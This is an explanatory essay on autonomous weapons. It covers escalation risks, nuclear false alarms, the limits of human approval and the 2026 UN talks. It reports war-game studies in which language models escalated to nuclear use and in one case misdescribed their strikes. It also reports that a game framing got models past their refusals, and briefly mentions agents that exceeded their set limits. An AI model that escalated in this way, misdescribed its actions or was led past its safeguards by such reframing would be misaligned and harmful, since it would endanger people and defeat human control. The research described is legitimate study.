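The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for autonomous weapons. He argues that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't feel the fear that can make soldiers shoot at imagined threats or the anger that can make them take revenge. A robot also has no life to lose, so it can hold fire until someone has been clearly identified as an enemy, even if the delay gets it destroyed.

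The loss of the Tornado partly supports him. The crew fired because they believed a missile was coming for them, and waiting would probably have saved the two airmen. An unmanned battery with nobody nearby could have waited without putting anyone there at risk. But a Patriot battery usually protects troops or a city, so if it waits too long to fire at a real missile, other people die. The computer also classified the jet as a missile, though it felt no fear. The people who wrote its rules made them broad because they were worried about missing a real attack, and that kind of worry can make a program as quick to shoot as a frightened soldier.

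Fear and anger don't explain the other cases very well either. At Minab the known causes are an old database entry, haste and too little checking. In the Hornet's case the causes were a false track, an ambiguous order and an automatic setting. Given the same information, a machine without fear or anger would have made the same mistakes. If Riggs's sources are right, the crews who prevented further losses did so because they had become nervous about their own equipment.

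These cases don't refute Arkin, because they offer little evidence about the crimes he has in mind, such as soldiers killing prisoners or burning a village after an ambush. A machine that could reliably recognise a surrender might well do better than soldiers in those situations. To test his claim, researchers would need to know how often soldiers and machines each attack the wrong people in comparable situations. Waymo's record allows this kind of comparison for driving, because the company and the authorities count crashes and miles. Armies rarely publish how many people they wrongly attack, and no army has used autonomous weapons against people widely enough to allow a fair comparison with its infantry.

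Arkin's argument also assumes that whoever gives the orders wants the laws of war obeyed.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon came into conflict over fully autonomous weapons. Much of the dispute was about whether current AI systems are accurate enough to select and attack targets without a person. Gizmodo linked the dispute to Minab by mentioning the Pentagon's fight for autonomous weapons in the headline of its report on the preliminary findings about the school. But Minab isn't good evidence for either side, because people approved that strike. It shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee a correct target, which someone might take as a reason either to remove the human or to give the human more time.

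The Patriot's record is more useful here because it shows that a single accuracy figure isn't enough to judge how dangerous a weapon is. Suppose an armed drone enters a town with 100 enemy fighters and 10,000 civilians, and its program classifies 99% of each group correctly. It identifies 99 of the fighters but also mistakes 100 civilians for fighters. If it attacks everyone it has classified as a fighter, more than half of the people it attacks are civilians. For civilians to make up only one in a hundred of those attacked, the program could misclassify no more than one civilian in 10,000.

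On a warship far from any shipping lane, almost everything that approaches at the speed of a missile is a missile, so the same 99% might be acceptable. Someone can therefore support the Phalanx and oppose the drone without contradiction. A fair comparison also has to include what soldiers would do in that town, since they misjudge people too, and artillery shells can kill anyone near where they land.

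Better accuracy would answer the objection that the drone kills people by mistake, but it would not help with wrongful orders.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The American military is expanding its use of such systems. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has drawn the lesson from Ukraine that an army needs a system built to adapt as fast as possible, rather than one war-winning type of drone. He wants soldiers, engineers and companies to work together to change weapons quickly in response to what happens in battle.

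A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that says the command should reach "initial operational capability", meaning it can begin its work, by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027. A new command of this rank needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass any.

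Despite its name, the command's mission covers cheap unmanned systems in general, and many of these may have human pilots for years. Fast adaptation could make them safer, because engineers could correct a fault like the Patriot's broad classification rules within weeks. But it could also mean that crews receive new software before anyone knows how it fails.

Preparing operators for these weapons may take longer than preparing the weapons. The memo gave the Pentagon until 4 December 2026 to direct the armed services on new career fields for robotics. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley wrote that operators of systems as complex as the Patriot need several years of full-time work just to become competent.

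## Could automated forces start or widen a war before leaders could stop them?

When a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, nobody fired back, because the two countries were allies. An enemy with automated forces might have fired back within seconds, and the Patriots might then have fired again. A single mistake could start or widen a war this way, even if every machine followed its rules.

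Suppose countries A and B both keep armed drones and automatic missile batteries around a narrow strait:

1. One of A's drones classifies a distress flare from B's ship as a missile launch. Its rules require it to fire at the ship, and it does.
2. B's battery on the shore detects the attack. Its rules require it to destroy the drone and the vessel that launched it.
3. A's forces detect the loss of a vessel and its crew. Their rules for this case allow a strike on the battery, which stands on B's soil.
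4. B's forces answer a strike on B's soil by firing at A's nearest airfield.
5. The leaders of both countries receive their first reports.

The flare fooled one drone, and every later reply was a correct response to a real attack. When the leaders investigate, they find dead sailors and accurate evidence that the other side attacked them. Switching off the machines may not end the fighting, because people now have their own reasons to continue.

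Whether the fighting grows or dies out depends on both sides' rules together:

growth per round = shots A returns for each one it receives × shots B returns for each one it receives

The fighting grows if the two sides' ratios of shots returned to shots received multiply to more than 1, and fades if they multiply to less than 1. If both sides return two shots for one, and each reply takes two seconds, they will have fired 1,023 shots within 18 seconds of A's first shot. The fighting can grow even if one side holds back. If B answers only every second shot but A returns three for one, the product is 3 × ½ = 1.5. Neither government can calculate this beforehand, because armies keep their rules for returning fire secret.

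A program may decide in a thousandth of a second, but physical weapons still take time to reach their targets, and they run out. Very fast escalation is therefore most likely where opposing forces are close together or fight through computer networks. A network attack could have much wider effects if it accidentally damaged systems that control nuclear weapons, because the other side might think a nuclear strike was about to follow.

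### The fear of being slower

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls this kind of runaway fighting a "flash war", after stock market flash crashes. He pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the market's circuit breakers. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody has the authority to halt two opposing armies. Each would have to stop its own forces, and whichever stopped first would be exposed to the other's fire.

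Armies may build automated forces even if they would rather not. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that militaries have to go faster to keep up with each other. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, cited Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond to rivals whose machines made decisions faster but made bad ones.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied how this pressure affects deterrence, the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that expects the slower side to lose within hours has a reason to give its weapons more freedom to fire. In a crisis, it also has a reason to attack first, and its rival can reason the same way.

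Horowitz also argues that leaders are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces could survive an attack and strike back. If he is right, the countries with the most to fear from a false alarm are the most likely to rely on automation.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the alarm to test software that simulated an attack and somehow got into the live warning display. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear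 war, but the president was not aboard.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes because satellite data did not confirm any missiles. According to another collection from the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The accounts therefore differ on how quickly people recognised the mistake.

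In one of these alarms, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at three in the morning that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced that the country had to hit back. One minute before he planned to call Carter, he heard that other warning systems had detected nothing. The 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, following a memoir by the former defense secretary Robert Gates, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

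The June alarm came from a much smaller fault. NORAD's computer regularly sent messages showing that "000" missiles had been launched. A 46-cent chip apparently failed, some of the zeros became twos, and the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see such an alert on their screens and order one in reply, which could start a "chain reaction". An unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had the same safeguards. The danger was the same as in the strait but on a larger scale, and people were still making the decisions.

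On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers wrongly reported one American missile and then four more to Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a warning centre. He judged the alarm was false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but later reprimanded him over paperwork.

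### What would an automatic responder have done?

A machine that controlled retaliation and followed its rules perfectly would have started a nuclear war on each of these three dates if those rules were to launch whenever the warning computer reported an attack. If the rules had also required confirmation from a second, independent kind of sensor, it would not have launched on any of them.

The requirement for confirmation isn't easy to write correctly. In 1979 three command centres saw the false attack, but all three were looking at the output of one computer, so a rule requiring three centres to agree would not have helped. A strict rule also creates a risk, because an enemy who destroyed the radars first could prevent the confirmation and so the retaliation. Designers who worry about that have a reason to relax the rule. Designers also can't foresee every false signal. In 1960 a warning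 radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon.

Petrov's reasoning could also be written as a rule, such as "ignore any attack with fewer than 100 missiles". That rule would have worked in 1983 but not in 1979, when the screens showed roughly what a real attack would look like. People prevented disaster in 1979 by checking other sensors, which a machine can also do. A person has the advantage in situations the rules don't cover, provided there is time to think.

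Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would have had to act on his report, so it is too simple to say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that nuclear retaliation required confirmation from several sources. But Petrov was certain that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack, and a chain of human checks gives little protection if each person trusts the one before.

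The American defense secretary, Harold Brown, told Carter that more false alarms were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, is less confident. He argues that the same alarms could have ended worse during a political crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system much closer to an automatic responder. Soviet leaders wanted it because they feared an American strike would kill them before they could retaliate. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would send firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

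None of the three false alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions, since no bomb had exploded. Such a system might even make leaders more patient, because they have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning if they trust that retaliation will follow their deaths. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that Perimeter relied on so few people and so much automation. If it misidentified an earthquake as an explosion while the telephone lines were down, only those few officers could have prevented a launch.

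### RAND's war game

RAND's exploratory 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* used a war game to study automated forces in a conventional conflict. The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate actions widened the conflict without anyone intending it.

The players used the autonomy settings partly to signal resolve. An enemy facing weapons that fire by themselves can see that nobody may be able to call them off. This loss of control makes the threat more believable, but also more dangerous. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may likewise be more credible because people have less control over them.

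RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. If a ship turns away to show goodwill, a program that only calculates threats may classify the turn as a move to a better firing position.

One game can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have controlled their weapons more tightly, and the results also depend on what the designers assumed about machines that did not yet exist.

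### Language models as national leaders

Computers can play war games far more often than people can. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had language models choose moves from a list in simplified conflicts and found that several tended to escalate.

Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Now and then an "accident" replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it wasn't deliberate.

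At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, and in 95% of the games a side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, a limited strike on a military target. The rates for each model were:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats against cities | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

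The figures for tactical use may be slightly too high, because they seem to include every move at that level or above, and two of the higher moves are only threats. Of the three cases of all-out war, Gemini chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and an accident escalated it to all-out war. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

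None of the models ever chose any of the eight concessions available to them. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A test without a deadline would have made it look far safer than it was. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. In one story, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation".

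The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme move generally gained territory, and threats against cities counted fully only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so a model that tried to win had good reason to use one. This is a serious weakness in a test of whether models are warlike. It matters less for learning what they do when their orders and the scoring favour escalation, because a real government could set up a model that way by mistake.

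League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested the effect of goals more directly. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Their AI players led two nuclear powers with an old border dispute and described their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a list. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

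The researchers ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to know whether the escalation comes from the models, their training data or the design of the game. If the goal the players were given caused it, the result resembles Wiener's fear of a machine that wins on points while its nation perishes. The order to settle the dispute did not mention nuclear weapons, and nobody had told the players how much the dispute mattered.

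Whether a model refuses also depends on how the question is worded. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models played. A safeguard that reacts to the word "nuclear" may not work in a military program that calls the strike "option 10".

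All this is weak evidence about weapons in service. Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and the models he tested already have successors. The models may also repeat history instead of judging the situation. In League and Dawson's games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what else had happened. The automatic weapons most likely to shoot at each other run much narrower programs that involve no reasoning about credibility. The games are more relevant to software that advises commanders, since a hurried commander may accept its advice.

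### Would people do better?

Human leaders also start wars, and they have often misjudged how an opponent would respond. In 1914 the great powers of Europe went from an assassination to a general war in 37 days without computers. Diplomats failed to prevent the war, but they had those 37 days to try. Automated forces could take that time away, even if their individual decisions were no worse than a human's.

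*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive, and the scenario's framing strongly influenced them. The experts knew they were playing a game, so they may have been bolder than they would be in a real crisis. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne points out that this is a short record and may owe something to luck.

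Armies have a strong reason to avoid weapons they can't call back, because a commander whose drones might start a war against his wishes has lost control of his forces and may lose his job or his country. This probably keeps many generals from giving their weapons as much autonomy as engineers could build in. But the reason is weaker for weapons meant for use after a country has suffered a nuclear attack. Two years before its war game, RAND described a Russian plan for an underwater drone, Status-6, that would carry a nuclear weapon across the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. A voyage of 7,000 kilometres would take almost three days, long enough for leaders to change their minds, but messages are hard to send underwater, so they might be unable to recall the drone.

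Faster machines can also give people more time. In the early 1960s, American radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. Satellites that detected the heat of a launch later increased this to between 25 and 30 minutes, and in 1979 satellite data helped show that an apparent attack was not real. A computer that compares sensor data in a second leaves the president more of those minutes. Horowitz warns that automated early warning can also produce more false alarms and lacks human judgement. But people have a chance to check a false warning before acting on it, and no such chance after a mistaken launch, so the case for automating detection is much stronger than the case for automating the response.

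### Promises about nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. Russia joined neither statement. Neither is a treaty or provides for inspections, which would be difficult because a country would have to reveal how it commands its nuclear forces. Outsiders don't know how Perimeter has developed since the early 1990s.

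A government could keep such a promise and still rely heavily on software. RAND's paper on Status-6 pointed out that an AI system can advise people about escalation without being connected to any launcher. Brzezinski was a human in the loop, and he was a minute from calling the president about an attack that existed only in a computer. Biden and Xi's promise also doesn't cover conventional forces. If automated drones and missile batteries had already destroyed each other's bases, people would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they would have to do so during a war that none of them had chosen.

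## Can human approval and legal limits keep automated force under control?

Governments often answer worries about automated weapons by promising that a person will approve each attack. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many cases the person making the final decision may not have enough information, enough time or the ability to challenge the system's recommendation, Oliverio reports.

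Human control requires enough time, good information and the freedom to refuse. An officer with an hour to think can only guess if all he sees is a dot on a map, and excellent pictures don't help if he has five seconds to study them. An officer who sees that the target is a school may still let the strike go ahead if he expects to lose his post for stopping it. Smaller obstacles matter too, because a tired operator will refuse less often if approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation.

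The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 approved the attack, but they had little information, about a minute to decide, and training that discouraged them from doubting the system.

Witnesses at the hearing also warned that AI can influence the decisions that lead to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for it. Requiring human approval may then determine who is blamed without reducing the chance of a mistake.

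### How many targets can one person check?

The time an operator has for each target is simple to calculate:

seconds per target = 3,600 ÷ recommendations per hour

Suppose a proper check takes four minutes. The operator spends one minute reading why the software recommended the target, a minute and a half comparing the entry with a recent picture, one minute looking for people, schools and hospitals nearby, and half a minute deciding. These figures are invented, and a real check might take hours for a building in a city or a few seconds for a tank in an empty desert.

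| Recommendations per hour | Seconds for each, with one operator | Operators needed for four-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 240 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 4 |
| 300 | 12 | 20 |

Now suppose that one operator receives 60 recommendations an hour and that three of them are wrong. A proper check catches 90% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. He has time to check 15, and has to do something about the other 45:

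- If he refuses everything he hasn't checked, about 14 strikes go ahead each hour, and a wrong one gets through about once in 13 hours.
- If he approves everything he hasn't checked, about 59 strikes go ahead each hour, and more than two of them are wrong.

A person has approved every strike in both cases. Approving the unchecked targets leads to about 30 times as many wrong strikes but also four times as many strikes altogether, so a commander who judges operators by how many targets they get through encourages them to approve targets without checking. For approval to work, the army has to employ more operators or accept that some targets will escape because nobody has time to check them.

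Armies can ease the problem by checking some targets in advance. Buildings don't move, so analysts can examine them weeks before a war, leaving the hourly limit to matter mainly for vehicles and people. But nobody corrected the entry for the school in Minab in time. Software could also sort the recommendations so that people spend most of their time on the doubtful ones. This works only if the software can identify those, and the school would probably have looked like an easy case.

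Even an operator who has four minutes may not use them well, because of automation complacency.

### Which controls work at machine speed?

Human approval is only one way to control a weapon. Other methods protect against different dangers, and some don't depend on how fast a person can react.

| Control | What it mainly protects against | Does it work when machines act faster than people? | Military cost |
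|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Wrong targets, and criminal orders if the person refuses them | Yes, if the weapon waits | Slower fire, more staff, and a radio link that an enemy can jam |
| A person watches and can veto | Mistakes that take a while to do harm | No | Staff and a radio link |
| Limits on area, duration, target type and number of attacks | Mistakes that continue or spread, and orders that have gone out of date | Yes | Missed targets, and limits that an enemy can exploit |
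| A ban on some weapons | Uses that other controls can't make acceptable | Yes | Loss of a weapon that a rival may keep |

A weapon that needs human approval can't fire before its operator decides, but the delay may be fatal. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds and the operator needs 30 to approve a shot, the ship needs a gun that can fire without approval. A human supervisor with a veto lets the gun fire in time, but the gun may also make a mistake before anyone can stop it.

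Limits on scope avoid this problem because people set them before the weapon starts. Suppose a gun attacks ten targets a minute and its crew needs six minutes to notice a fault and switch it off. The gun could attack 60 wrong targets before it is switched off. If it has to stop after four attacks until someone renews its permission, it can attack at most four, however long the crew takes.

A limit on duration helps when circumstances change. If a drone's permission to bomb a bridge expires after half an hour, the drone can't act on that order the next day, after a ceasefire has begun. A limit on area lets a commander check that area for civilians beforehand. Limits can also slow an accidental war. In the invented exchange between two countries' forces that reached 1,023 shots in 18 seconds, the automatic firing would have ended after at most 20 shots if each side's machines had been required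 to stop after ten and wait for a person.

An enemy who learns the limits can exploit them by firing eleven missiles at a ship whose gun stops after ten attacks, or by hiding tanks until a drone's half-hour time limit expires. A limit on each weapon also does little if a thousand drones share a flaw and each may attack once, so a commander also needs a limit for the whole force.

The limits also have to hold, unlike those OpenAI set for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A weapon's fuel and ammunition limit it whatever its program does, and a separate timer that cuts power to the trigger may be nearly as dependable. A limit that the targeting program has to apply to itself is weaker. Limits on area can also fail if an enemy jams the satellite signal that a drone uses to navigate, because the drone may not detect that it has left the area.

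None of this stops a commander who sets the limits himself and intends a crime. He can draw the permitted area around a crowd of demonstrators. People or machines that refuse such orders might stop him. A ban might also help by keeping his forces from acquiring weapons that hunt people, though a ruler who expects to need them may ignore it. Bans are also hard to check, because the only difference between a drone that needs approval and one that doesn't can be the software.

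### The American standard

Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Oliverio, writing in September 2026, cites the 2023 version of the directive.

This wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. There is good reason to leave this open, because the right amount depends on the situation. When a warship is under missile attack, the only useful judgment may be the captain's decision about when to switch the guns to automatic. In a town full of civilians, someone may need to look at every target, but a rule that required this everywhere would leave the ship defenceless.

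The drawback is that a department that wants to use a weapon also decides what "appropriate" means. A weapon can also allow human judgment without giving people much chance to use it. An operator who gets 60 recommendations an hour can refuse any of them, but doesn't have time to judge most of them properly.

The department's own goals also create pressure to shorten the time for human judgment. Its 2023 AI adoption strategy included the goal of "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it). Its 2026 strategy sets the goal of an "AI-first" fighting force, with military procedures redesigned around what AI can do. Neither goal contradicts the directive, but a commander under orders to be fast has a reason to treat a small amount of judgment as appropriate.

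### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants more specific, binding international rules. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. Armies could use other autonomous weapons, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Under these rules, an army could keep a gun that shoots down missiles but not a drone that searches for men with rifles.

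The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out a proposed ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using them would not seriously risk breaking the law. The weapons would have to recognise civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, because the law protects both groups.

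The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups and criminals might obtain them as well.

Arkin, who hopes that machines will fight more lawfully than soldiers, could object that a ban would keep armies from using a machine that recognised surrender better than people do. If someone built one, the ICRC's argument about combat would be much weaker. Its worries about police and armed groups would remain, because an accurate weapon would be at least as useful to a dictator as an inaccurate one.

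The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons that remain legal to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because their status doesn't change from day to day. Other objects become military targets only temporarily. An army may attack a civilian bus while it is carrying soldiers, but a weapon programmed to attack the bus may strike after it has gone back to carrying commuters, when it is no longer a lawful target.

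This limit would put armies at some disadvantage, because they couldn't send an autonomous weapon after a civilian lorry full of ammunition, and an enemy who knew that would use civilian lorries. It also wouldn't prevent every fatal mistake. The Patriot missile system was supposed to shoot at enemy missiles and aircraft, which are military by nature, and it still killed three friendly airmen.

### The expert report of 4 September 2026

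Governments discuss rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries. They used it to ban blinding laser weapons before such weapons were widely used, a precedent the International Committee of the Red Cross often cites. The members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 looking for elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That afternoon the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had suggested that they "stop the clock", according to the United Nations transcript. The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

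He summarised the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that the laws of war apply to it, and requires control and human judgment so that its use complies with those laws. It also lists ways to reduce risks and covers responsibility and accountability.

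The expert group, GGE on LAWS, chose a broad description. Its earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The chair explained on the last day that the final version also depends on what a system is capable of. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on what a system is designed for or mainly does. The chair also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that officers have picked and a class of targets, such as tanks, from which the machine chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class falls under the description.

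Defining weapons by capability stops an army from escaping the rules by adding an approval button to a drone that can also attack without it. But the description excludes a weapon that can't fire until someone presses the button, even if that person has only two seconds for each target. It also excludes software that only recommends targets, and Mysyshyn's testimony was largely about people who rely on such software. A treaty based on this description would not have covered the strike on Minab.

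The experts reached agreement partly by removing language from the draft. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and some other countries insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, and the weapons' predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In August the ICRC had called the draft's requirements for predictability and reliability essential, because people have little control over a weapon if they can't tell what it will do.

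Some of the reasons for the cuts were legal. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the adoption, the chair said that some countries didn't think terms in the paragraph on these requirements were agreed in the laws of war or understood by everyone in the same way. He had also dropped another paragraph because some countries thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties they already had. The final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which preserves part of what the missing words were meant to secure.

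The report is not legally binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal duties and doesn't require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

### Who wanted a treaty, and why?

Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way, which could undermine it. New Zealand wanted binding rules because they would last and would set the same duties for everyone. Brazil and Mexico said the experts had identified the issues well enough to start negotiating, and Mexico added that the law has to develop as fast as the technology.

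Counts of the treaty's supporters differ because they measure different things:

- In a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 countries backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).
- Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by a campaign for a treaty, counts 130 countries that support binding rules.
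- Human Rights Watch counts 76 that were ready to move on to negotiations by September, of which 70 belong to the CCW.

A country can vote for a resolution without committing itself to much, so the smallest figure is probably the best guide to how many countries would soon help write a treaty.

Russia said at the United Nations preparatory meeting that the existing laws of war fully apply to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. It thought such weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that people must control them, but wanted each country to decide how. Russia is right that an attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon is used. But existing law doesn't specify how long an operator should have to check a target. If each country decides for itself, one country may count a single approval for a whole day of attacks as control.

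The United States wanted the experts to keep working out how existing law applies, and when an army should review a weapon again after modifying it. It asked for several more years, more meetings and smaller groups of specialists, and suggested that countries tell each other how they carry out their legal duties. It said the group needed to stay up to date because technology was changing quickly, which Austria and Mexico cited as a reason to hurry.

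Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), which relays Reuters, lists Israel, Russia and the United States as opponents of the plan for binding rules. Israel has an obvious motive because it makes the Harpy, a loitering munition that such rules might restrict. This motive is inferred from what Israel produces, not from what it told the conference.

Singapore shared the hope for binding rules, but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries best able to build these weapons stayed out. India asked for rules that don't hold back legitimate research, and pointed out that countries face different threats.

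### The conference of November 2026

The members of the CCW met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

The account of the talks in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws on Politico and NPR. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued talking informally to get around Russia's veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document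 with both binding and non-binding parts.

Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), a Romanian report based on The Guardian. The same report lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

When the conference ended on 21 November, its members had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The agreement doesn't commit anyone to binding rules. The experts may still recommend them, according to A News, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to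 a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity.

The new work also has to proceed by consensus, so in 2028 a single country will again be able to block the result. Supporters of a treaty could instead use Article 8 of the convention, which lets any member propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN has to call a negotiating conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 members, and 70 had already said in September that they were ready to negotiate. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as countries did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Either way, they could write a treaty without Russia's consent, but it would bind Russia only if Russia joined.
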